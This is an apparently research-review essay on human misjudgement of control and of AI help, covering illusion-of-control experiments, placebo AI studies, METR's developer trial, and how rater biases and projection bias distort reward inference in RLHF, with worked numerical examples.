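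When Klusowski and colleagues hid a prize in one of several boxes, some of the people who chose a box rated it as more likely to win. However, ratings from before and after the choice showed that they already believed this before choosing. Suppose 30% of people think the middle box of three is lucky. If everyone chooses, all of these people take the middle box, so 30% of the choosers say that their own box has the best chance. If a researcher assigns the boxes at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one, so just 10% of the group says this, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that choosing a box triples the illusion.

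In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the box experiment with 3,064 people and told all of them that the three boxes had equal chances. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% still gave the boxes unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who received one at random and 20.7% of those who gave their odds before they had a box. People who held more superstitious beliefs, such as belief in horoscopes, were more likely to give unequal odds.

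Clark and Wohl suspect that this criticism is aimed at a simplified version of Langer's idea. Choice was only one of the four features she named, and a lottery player who picks family birthdays may well believe that more than chance is involved. That seems fair, but choice would then be a way of acting on a false belief rather than the source of it. There is now fairly strong evidence that letting people choose does not by itself make them believe they have control. The evidence is weaker for involvement, which the box experiments didn't test.

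### When people really do have control

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argue that people seemed to overestimate their control in general only because researchers had focused on situations where people had little. Across three studies, people who had a lot of control underestimated it. In *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins describes an experiment in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People whose clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time overestimated their control, those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it, and those whose clicks always worked judged it about right.

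Gino and colleagues explain both errors by saying that people's estimates are imprecise. Suppose someone who is unsure gives an answer halfway between the truth and 50%. If their clicks work 15% of the time, they will say 32.5%, and if their clicks work 85% of the time, they will say 67.5%. This doesn't require any wish to feel powerful. At 0% there is also no room to guess too low, so any mistake has to be an overestimate. (The accurate judgments at 100% don't fit the halfway rule, perhaps because it is easy to notice that a click never fails.)

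The data are in question because Gino has faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying results in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, a page about who handled this article's data, Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files. He adds that he and others have since repeated the second of the three studies and largely reproduced its results. I am therefore still inclined to believe the finding, but the replication is better evidence for it than the original.

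This means no single correction will work for labels. An editor who rewrites most of a chatbot's draft and claims half the credit may be claiming too little, while one who fixes two commas and claims a tenth is probably claiming too much. Subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's claimed influence would make the second editor's report more accurate but the first editor's less accurate.

### Settings that do nothing

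Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. The experimenters gave some patients a dial and led them to believe it could reduce the gas. The dial had no effect on the air, but these patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious than the others. Their reports of feeling calmer were presumably true, even though they were wrong about the dial.

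Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, tested something similar in software, using settings that supposedly adjusted a social media feed but did nothing. According to Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, the settings increased users' satisfaction, trust and feeling of control. The effect may not be dependable, as a study by an overlapping team, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, is titled *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*.

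This is the closest of the software findings to a false belief in control. However, Langer's office workers knew they were in a lottery, whereas the feed's users had a good reason for their mistake: they saw a labelled setting and sensibly assumed that it did something.

Suppose users rate a feed at 5 out of 7, and the same feed with a dummy slider at 5.5. A system that picks designs by their ratings will learn to add the slider. If the company introduces a new way of ranking posts at the same time, ratings of the new ranking will be half a point too high, and a model trained on them will favour whatever posts that ranking happened to show. The slider does the most damage when only some versions of the feed have it, because if they all do, the half point cancels out when the system compares them.

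The higher ratings accurately measure how satisfied a company's users are, but they don't accurately measure the posts.

### Imaginary help from AI

Kosch and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning AI changes how people judge their own performance. In their first experiment, 255 people unscrambled 20 words each. One group read that an AI system would adjust the difficulty based on their errors. A second group read that the system would adjust it based on their heart rate and emotions, measured through a webcam. A third group read that the difficulty would not be adjusted. There was no AI system, and everyone had the same puzzles.

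People who expected help from the error-based system predicted higher performance than people who expected no help (p = 0.001), and afterwards they also rated their performance higher (p = 0.022). The two groups solved similar shares of the puzzles, 71.1% and 70.6% respectively. The webcam story had no reliable effect on the predictions or the ratings.

The story did have an effect in the second experiment, where the same 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam system and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the system and 21.1 without, and they also rated their performance with it higher afterwards. They actually solved about 24.5 (61.2%) with it and 24.3 (60.8%) without. The story led people to expect a difference that didn't exist, but their forecast for the fake system was almost exactly right, while their forecast for working alone was about three puzzles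 too low.

Telling people that an AI system is bad doesn't necessarily stop them from thinking it helps them. In the main experiment of *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen, with a fake AI system either "active" or "inactive". About half of them had read that the system made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. On average, participants still estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the system and 130 without it, combining estimates from before and after the task. Their accuracy was about 90% in both conditions, or roughly 180 out of 200, so they underrated themselves with and without the system.

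Careful reading helped a little. In a follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people and made about half of them pass a quiz on it. Those who had to pass the quiz no longer expected to give more correct answers with the system, though they still expected to be faster.

Unlike Kosch and colleagues, Kloft and colleagues also found a tiny real improvement. People were 0.7 percentage points more accurate and 7 milliseconds faster when the system was "active". If expecting help caused this, people who reported doing better with the system were right, although the system itself didn't help them. However, the difference in speed was no larger among people who said afterwards that they had believed in the system, which makes that explanation less convincing.

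The expectation can also fade with use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, and told them it was AI-enhanced in two of the three rounds. On a seven-point scale, the students' expected performance averaged 5.6 for each "AI" round and 3.6 for the other. Their speed and accuracy did not differ reliably between the rounds, and neither did the ratings of workload and usability they gave afterwards. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

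In interviews, though, many of the students said they had noticed the AI support, some described the mouse as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick. A dataset of the rating scales would have shown little sign of the false description, but one of written comments would have included praise for a feature that didn't exist.

These experiments show that people expect too much of a tool and, in some cases, that work done with it is rated too highly. This is not strong evidence for an illusion of control, because a person who wrongly expects software to make puzzles easier may still have accurate beliefs about their own influence.

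### Judging work done with real AI

People can be right that help improved their performance and still misjudge how well they did. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments by Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues. About 500 people worked on logic problems from the US law school admission test, half of them using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did better but overestimated their performance, and those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated it more.

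The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, so participants' overconfidence about their scores is unlikely to have come from a wish to please the researchers. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often they just pasted the question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer, so they may have misjudged its ability as much as their own.

Overconfidence isn't universal, either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six final-test questions they would get right. On average, their predictions were too low by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the other four groups, though the differences between groups weren't significant. The difficulty of the test might explain why this result differs from the one for the law school problems. Gino and colleagues suggest that people's estimates of their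 control lean towards the middle. If their score predictions do the same, they will be too high on a hard test and too low on an easy one.

Estimates of time saved are further off. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to predict how long simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message, would take them alone and with help from either a chatbot or another person. Then 1,001 people, 307 of whom had also made predictions, were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with AI. Those asked about the chatbot predicted that it would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not significantly different from zero. On the easier versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

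People predicted fairly accurately how long a task would take them alone, but they expected it to take 43 seconds with AI when it took 86. Writing the prompt took more than half of those 86 seconds. People asked about human help expected it to save much less time, only about 11 seconds, even though the helper would be another, highly intelligent participant.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the belief. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The experiment took place in a single session, so these differences may partly reflect habit.

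Before METR's trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut them by 20%, but the logged times were 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that corresponds to a forecast of 76 minutes, a later estimate of 80 and a measured time of 119. After doing the work, the developers had raised their estimate by only 4 of the 43 minutes needed to match the measured time.

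A general belief that AI speeds up programming explains the errors of both the developers and the outside experts more simply than an illusion of control does. The developers decided how to use the tools and may have overrated their skill with them. But METR also collected forecasts from economists and machine-learning researchers, who had no influence over the work. The economists predicted time savings of 39% and the researchers 38%, and both groups were further from the measured result than the developers were.

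METR has since published an inconclusive update and a survey of people's own estimates, but neither shows whether the gap between estimated and logged times has closed. A developer who reports a large time saving today may well be right, so the trial is no basis for deciding how much to subtract from such a report.

### Raters who steer what they rate

None of these experiments directly tested whether paid raters overestimate their influence on the outputs they label. Klusowski and colleagues came closest, because they recruited most of their participants on Mechanical Turk, where AI researchers also find raters. If workers there don't feel luckier when they pick their own lottery number, raters probably won't think better of a chatbot's answer just because they picked the topic.

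The risk seems greater when raters write their own prompts. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so an improvement after rewording may be luck. Langer and Jane Roth reported that an early run of successes in a game of pure chance can make people feel more in control. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two attempts from 2022 to repeat this finding. One succeeded, with a smaller effect than expected, and the other had mixed results.

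A rater whose first few rewordings happen to work might similarly decide that a model is easy to steer, and give it a high score for following instructions. Another rater with the same model and a worse start would give it a lower score. Averaging their scores would remove much of the error due to luck, because some raters have good luck and others bad. But it wouldn't remove a shared belief that rewording helps more than it does. To detect that, a developer would have to run the original prompts again and check how often the answers improve without rewording.

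## What does a learning system infer from people who misjudge control?

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. It usually relies on the standard choice model and assumes, though developers rarely say so, that people know what their actions will lead to. Someone who overestimates their control violates this assumption. Because the system's model of the person doesn't include false beliefs, it can only fit their behaviour by adjusting the reward, so it records a mistaken belief as a preference. Most of the evidence for this comes from formal models and simulated people, with a few small experiments on real people.

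### A gamble that looks like a preference

Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by changing the probabilities a simulated person believes. For each action, they replace the true probability P of every outcome with P^n divided by the sum of P^n over all outcomes. With n = 1, the person's beliefs are accurate. With a higher n, the most likely outcome seems more certain than it is, and as n grows, the person acts as if each action had one guaranteed result. With n close to 0, every possible outcome seems about equally likely.

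Suppose someone can choose between a sure 3 and a gamble that wins 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, so a well-informed person takes the 3. With n = 2, the believed chance of winning is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The gamble now seems worth about 3.8, so the person gambles.

An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate has to explain the choice differently. If a win is worth w, the gamble is only reasonable when 0.6w − 4 is at least 3, so the observer infers that winning is worth at least about 11.7. The observer could instead conclude that losing is no worse than −7.5 for the person. Both conclusions are wrong and make the person look keener on risk than they are.

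Watching more choices doesn't correct the error. Under the standard choice model with β = 1, this person gambles 70% of the time. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate, and explains the choices only by how much the person values winning, will settle on a value of 13.1 and grow more certain of it with every further choice. A system acting for the person on that estimate would gamble whenever the chance of winning was above 56%, but it should gamble only above 65%.

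### What the formula leaves out

With two outcomes, the formula raises the odds to the power n. If n = 2, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, so a 60% chance looks like 69%. But the formula lowers the odds of anything less likely than not, so a 20% chance of winning looks like 6%. A 50% chance stays at 50%. The formula therefore can't describe someone who is falsely confident in a long shot or who thinks they can influence a coin toss, which are the cases that made the illusion of control famous.

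It works better for someone who overestimates their control. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulated worlds, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. If it slips each way 10% of the time, a person with n = 2 believes 97% of moves will go as planned.

A separate formula for optimism does cover long shots. It multiplies each probability by e^(ω × value), where ω is the strength of the optimism, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With ω = 0.1, someone with a 20% chance of winning 10 and an 80% chance of losing 10 would see the chance of winning as 65%. However, this formula inflates the probability of good outcomes whether or not the person had anything to do with them. A faithful model of the illusion of control would exaggerate how much difference the person's own action makes, and neither formula is designed to do that.

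### When a wrong model is worse than none

To test reward inference, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random worlds, each with ten states and two possible actions. The system had to identify the true set of rewards, out of 64 possible sets, from up to 30 steps of a simulated person's behaviour. The score was the log loss, −ln of the probability that the system gives to the true set. A system that gives the true set a probability of 1 scores 0, one that gives all 64 sets equal probability scores 4.16, and one that is confidently wrong can score much worse.

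When the system knew exactly how each simulated person was biased, it could often infer rewards more easily from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour. This was true of all but one type of irrationality, for at least one strength of the bias. The illusion-of-control formula gave the second-best result, behind optimism.

The best setting was n = 0.1, which represents underestimated control, so this result does not favour overconfident demonstrators. With n = 0.1, an action with an 80% chance of one result and a 20% chance of another looks almost like a coin toss, at 53% to 47%.

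Bias can help a learner infer what a person wants by making their behaviour depend on it, as with the short-sighted driver who overtakes only if they like speed. Random error does this too. A perfectly rational person always takes something of positive value over nothing, but a noisy person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so the learner can infer its value from how often they take it.

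A system with the wrong model of the person loses this advantage. When Chan and colleagues had the system treat biased people as accurate but noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had kept its starting guess.

The gamble shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that a win is equally likely to be worth 10 or 13, and then sees ten choices, seven of them gambles. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate lowers the probability of the true value, 10, from 50% to less than 2%. An observer who knows that n = 2 raises it to 96%.

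The correction doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the simulations, a system that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed accurate beliefs. The gamble gives a similar result, up to a point. This is what different observers would eventually infer about the same person, whose real n is 2 and who values a win at 10:

| n that the observer assumes | Implied belief in winning | Inferred value of a win |
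|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate beliefs) | 60% | 13.1 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 11.4 |
| 2 (correct) | 69% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 77% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 84% | 6.6 |

A rough correction helps, but an observer who assumes n = 4 is further from the truth than one who makes no correction. This matters because people don't all misjudge control to the same degree, or even in the same direction.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a later and more reassuring analysis of how far the inferred reward can be from the real one when the model of the person is slightly wrong. In the worst case, the error can be very large. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but has a very different reward. This example is contrived, though, because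 the person departs from the model only at the exact actions that happen to be in the dataset.

Hong and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the person's real and modelled behaviour. The proof requires choices to respond smoothly to rewards. For example, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again.

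When people have false beliefs about what actions lead to, the gap in behaviour is also limited to at most the error in the believed probabilities multiplied by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)². The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. The limit guarantees that the inferred reward will become accurate as the model of the person does, but it is so loose that it gives little indication of how large the error will be in practice.

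Their simulations are more informative about the size of the error. In three small grid-worlds, 30% of moves went astray, and the simulated people underestimated that rate. The more they underestimated it, the more they preferred a distant goal to a nearby safe stopping place. The error in the inferred reward also grew, though it stayed small when the misjudgement was small.

I don't think this contradicts the bleaker result, because the two teams measured different things. Log loss depends on how much probability the system assigns to the exact truth, while Hong and colleagues measured the distance between the estimate and the truth. In the gamble example, the probability assigned to the true value falls below 2%, but the estimate of 13.1 is only about a third too high. For a system that acts on its best estimate, distance is probably the better measure of harm.

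### Misjudging what the machine can do

In RLHF, raters mostly judge behaviour that they didn't produce, but they can still misjudge its consequences, for example because they are wrong about the abilities of the system in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study this error in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. It is related to the illusion of control but differs from it, since a rater who overestimates a self-driving car's abilities isn't overestimating their own influence.

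One example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater watches a clip in which the car drives the cliff road perfectly. Whether the rater should prefer that clip depends on whether the trained car can repeat that drive, and on what it would do next.

The belief-based preference model is the standard choice model, except that it scores clip A by the sum of the advantages of its actions, with later actions discounted, instead of by the reward r(A). The advantage of an action is how much better things will go if the machine takes it now than if the machine behaves as usual. The rater estimates this from their beliefs about how the machine behaves. Earlier models assume either that raters add up the rewards visible in the clip or that they judge each action as if the machine would behave perfectly from then on.

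A rater who wants the right outcome can still give the wrong label by misjudging how well the machine will act. For example, a machine might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that leads to a second choice, between a winning move worth +10 and a losing move worth −10. A rater who believes the machine will find the winning move 90% of the time values the risky action at 9 − 1 = 8 and prefers it. If the trained machine finds the winning move only 40% of the time, the risky action is really worth 4 − 6 = −2, and the label teaches the machine to prefer the worse action. If the rater instead expects 40% and the machine would achieve 90%, the rater prefers the safe action and gives up an average of 8.

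So raters shouldn't always assume a perfect machine. According to Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best machine that training on the given clips can produce, which may be far from perfect.

The damage also has a proven limit. If a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained machine's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20, which is the discounted total if the machine makes the same mistake, losing 2, at every step.

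The assumptions are that each clip shows a single action, raters choose without random error, and the machine stores a separate decision for every state and follows every label. A neural network trained on noisy comparisons meets none of these conditions.

When there are several errors at once, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest one into the same formula, which looks too generous. If a rater overrates one action by 5 and underrates the alternative by 5, the rated difference between them is wrong by 10, so doubling the limit would be safer.

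They then tested the idea on a simulated 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth +200, two cliff squares worth −200 and a cost of 1 per move. The machine moved at random some of the time, and the simulated raters had their own belief about how often this happened. The table gives the average return after training, with higher numbers being better:

| Random moves that raters assumed | Machine: 0% | Machine: 10% | Machine: 30% | Machine: 50% |
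|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the machine did best when the raters' belief was correct. The machine with 10% random moves was the exception, doing clearly better with raters who assumed it made none. Returns also don't fall steadily as beliefs become less accurate. For the machine that never moved at random, raters who expected 50% random moves gave more useful labels than those who expected 30%. For the machine with the most random moves, the worst labels came from raters who assumed 10% random moves rather than those who assumed none.

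These results support the claim that assuming a machine is perfect can make it perform worse, because the clumsier machines learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But the effect was fairly small (−4.07 against −3.70 for the machine with 30% random moves), and a more accurate belief doesn't reliably produce a better machine.

### Do these beliefs affect real labels?

In an experiment in the same article, Dandekar and colleagues asked 259 people for their preferences between videos of a simulated car, with 15 pairs per person. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before comparing the videos, one group watched the car drive well and overtake safely, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video.

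The people who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crashes would prefer cautious driving more strongly about two-thirds of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The analysis included only 138 people. Another 113 failed attention checks, partly because passing required them to say they were *extremely* confident that a car that crashes is worse than one that doesn't. The researchers then dropped eight more people at random to make the groups equal in size, although their statistical test doesn't require this.

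A bigger problem is that the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The videos could have changed which answers people felt sure about, so the groups may differ partly because the analysis kept different kinds of answers from each. The crash video may also have made people think about accidents without changing what they expected from the trained car. The viewers wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, but they wrote them straight after the video and may just have been describing it.

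Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. In a randomised trial with 211 people, they taught participants how a grid-world worked, then used written instructions to change that understanding. Participants' feedback changed with their beliefs about the grid-world, whether they were comparing two routes, correcting a route or deciding whether to switch the machine off.

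The trial is closer to the mistake in the gamble because it concerns what actions lead to, not how skilled the machine is. It shows that a rater's false belief can enter the labels. But Shaheen and colleagues gave the raters their beliefs, so the trial can't show how often raters overestimate control on their own.

### Inferring the goal and the mistake together

A system that might mistake a false belief for a preference could estimate both, and people's choices sometimes contain enough information to do this. In the gamble, a person who overestimates their chance of winning makes the same choices as one who values winning more. But the formula leaves a 50% chance unchanged whatever n is, so at even odds the person's choices depend only on what they want. With β = 1, someone who values the win at 10 would take the even gamble 5% of the time, and someone who values it at 13.1 would take it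 19% of the time. This method works only if the formula is right, and the formula would be wrong for a person who believes they can influence a coin toss.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid some of the guesswork by estimating people's beliefs first. Their system uses people's actions on tasks with known goals to infer which beliefs about the controls would make those actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer goals on new tasks.

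The first stage needs several tasks, because if the system has seen a person head for only one target, it can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight there. That explanation is harder to maintain when the person pursues many different targets. In simulations with people who had mixed up the controls, the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards, while a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

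Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When the system used this to infer what they were trying to do and adjusted their commands to match, they landed more often and crashed less often. This is good evidence that the system had learned something true about their beliefs, but the experiment didn't test whether it could infer an unknown goal from real people's behaviour.

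Developers can set people's goals in a game by telling them where to land, but this is harder with chatbot answers, because developers collect those labels to find out what people want. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, therefore infer rewards and beliefs together from ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that a person imagines how the robot should act and rates it higher the more closely its behaviour matches. The predicted rating is the top score multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the imagined robot would take each action. For a two-step clip with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60%, of the top score.

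In one simulation, the person wrongly believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. The joint method inferred rewards that were 12.2 away from the true ones, on a measure where 0 is perfect. When the same method assumed that the person understood the commands correctly, its error was 26.7 and it got the pattern of good and bad places backwards.

Gong and Zhang also asked people to rate a coffee-delivery robot that looked either like a person or like a plain machine on wheels. Raters thought the human-looking robot was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, although the experimenters had made it less likely to. They also cared more about it getting wet. From the ratings, the joint method correctly inferred which group cared more, while the version that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. This is encouraging but weak evidence,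 because only 12 people in each group gave usable answers and a random guess would be right half the time.

The joint method also depends on its assumptions about how people rate and which beliefs are plausible. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that more than one combination of rewards and beliefs can fit the same ratings, a problem for every method of this kind.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose an approach that doesn't require the system to know what the rater's false belief is. They assume that a rater scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it, plus V, an estimate of how well things will go after the clip ends. The system learns the rewards and V separately, then discards V, which should also remove any false belief about the future.

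For example, a rater might want a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid as quickly as possible, but wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A system that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct may conclude that the rater likes the left side, but a system with a separate V can correctly conclude that the rater expects good things to follow from the left side, and still learn that the reward is for the treasure.

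Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned rewards will rank possible futures as the rater would, on two conditions. A reward function must be able to describe what the rater wants, and the rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The rater can be wrong about that future, as long as their picture of the very long run doesn't depend on where it starts.

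The method needs a lot of data. On a grid of just 25 squares, the system needed about 15,000 simulated comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from pairs of clips that ended in the same place, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. A developer could choose such pairs deliberately, at least for robots and games.

The results also depend on how raters judge clips. If they judge by advantages, as Dandekar and colleagues propose, it matters which belief is wrong. Marklund and Van Roy show that with unlimited data, a false belief about the machine's skill need not do lasting harm if the rater understands how the world works. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose the rater expects the machine to find the winning move only 40% of the time and to play safe at the start. The rater scores the risky action at −2 compared with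 playing safe, then scores the winning move at +12 because it is 12 better than they expected at that point. These scores add up to 10, the true value of taking the risk and winning. A system that plans with them will therefore take the risk if it can reliably make the winning move.

A false belief about the world doesn't cancel out like this. A rater who thinks the grid wraps around gives a high score for moving left at the left edge, and a system that learns this score as a reward will keep sending the robot into the wall.

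## Why are forecasts of future preferences pulled toward present ones?

A rater may know what an answer will lead to and still misjudge how much anyone will want the result. Someone who compares two revision timetables on Monday has to guess which one they would want on Thursday, when they may be tired, bored or panicking. People usually predict the direction of such changes correctly but underestimate their size. Before dinner, for example, they know they will want less food afterwards, but they still expect to want more than they will.

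Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express this as a formula:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s′) + α × u(c, s)

Here c is the thing the person is judging, s is their present state (such as hungry, rested or in a hurry) and s′ is the state they will be in later. The function u gives how much they value c in each state. The strength of the bias, α, runs from 0, where the forecast is accurate, to 1, where the person expects to want exactly what they want now.

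Suppose a hurried rater has to say which of two answers they would find more useful on a calm day, and has an α of 0.5:

| | Value now, in a hurry | Value later, when calm | Forecast of the later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Short answer | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

The rater correctly expects that, once calm, they will like the detailed answer more and the short one a little less. But neither forecast moves far enough from their present preference, so they pick the short answer, which they will later like less than the detailed one. The forecasts are 8 − 6α for the detailed answer and 6 + α for the short one, so the rater makes the wrong choice whenever α is above 2/7 (about 0.29).

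Under the standard choice model with β = 1, hurried raters like this one would pick the detailed answer 18% of the time, and calm raters would pick it 88% of the time. If half the raters were hurried, 53% of the labels would favour the detailed answer. A reward model trained on them would learn a difference of only 0.13 between the two answers, when the true difference is 2.

Projection bias causes an error only when a label is meant to describe preferences at a time other than when it was given. If the developer wants to know what people prefer when they are in a hurry, a hurried labeller's preference for the short answer is the correct label.

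### Snacks, coats and convertibles

The best evidence for projection bias comes from psychology and economics, not from AI datasets. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack was due at one of the same two times. The table shows how many chose crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar over fruit:

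| | Will be hungry | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Has just eaten | 56% | 26% |

When choosing a snack for a week later, people allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected the choice, although it should not have. If the 78% and 26% reflect what people really want in each state, the standard choice model gives an α of about 0.31 for the hungry workers and 0.44 for those who had just eaten. This calculation is rough because both percentages are themselves forecasts. The difference between the two values also shows a limitation of the formula, which uses the same α in both directions. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that hungry people may be better or worse at imagining fullness than full people are at imagining hunger.

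These workers had plenty of experience with afternoon hunger, so inexperience can't fully explain the mistake. The formula describes the error but doesn't explain it. People may foresee their future state but underestimate how much it will change what they want, or they may underestimate how different the state itself will be. Loewenstein and colleagues say this distinction makes little difference to their model. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, consider a more psychological explanation, in which people start from how they feel now and don't adjust far enough. That fits the snack choices, since the workers did adjust, but too little.

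Projection bias also seems to affect purchases outside the laboratory. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather items such as winter clothing. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability that the customer returns the item rises by 3.95 percent. Returns are more informative than sales because a cold day might remind people that they need a coat, but that reminder shouldn't make them more likely to send it back. According to Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, this study puts α between 0.31 and 0.50.

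In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that people were more likely to buy a convertible when the sun was out. Projection bias is one possible reason, but sunshine may also just draw attention to the folding roof.

These errors don't always cancel out. Loewenstein and colleagues show that a buyer with only one chance to buy something durable is as likely to buy it wrongly as to pass it up wrongly. With many chances, though, the buyer will eventually shop on a day when it seems unusually attractive, so if returns are difficult, people will buy too much on average.

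The same could happen with a chatbot that lets users save a standing instruction such as "always be brief". Suppose the instruction stays in force for ten days and makes the user worse off by 1 on an average day, but better off by 3 on a hurried one. Its true value is −10. On a hurried day, a user with α = 0.5 expects each later day to be worth halfway between −1 and 3, so the instruction seems worth +10. The user has a chance to save it every time they are in a hurry and may forget to delete it. A developer who reads saved instructions as evidence of lasting preferences would then conclude that people want shorter answers than they do.

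### Tedious work

Labelling is often repetitive, and so was the work in Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just finished some than when they decided beforehand. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that the experiment implies an α of 0.27 to 0.53, but that this estimate depends on strong assumptions about how unpleasant extra work becomes.

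In one experiment on Mechanical Turk, people counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds per grid. After five grids, 298 people predicted how many more they would be willing to do for $3 once they had finished twenty. They guessed 22.1 on average, but after twenty grids they were willing to do only 17.0. Inexperience may explain part of this error, because nobody knew yet how dull the twentieth grid would be. On the other hand, people earned a bonus if their guess was close to their later answer, which gave them a reason to stick to the guess and may have hidden some of the bias.

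In *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021), the economist Marc Kaufmann uses a formal model, not an experiment, to work out how this affects people's plans. One of his examples is a student with α = 0.5 for whom each hour of study is worth 3. The unpleasantness of continuing starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every hour. At the start, she expects it to rise only half as fast, so she plans to study for six hours. After two hours she plans a total of four, and after three hours she stops.

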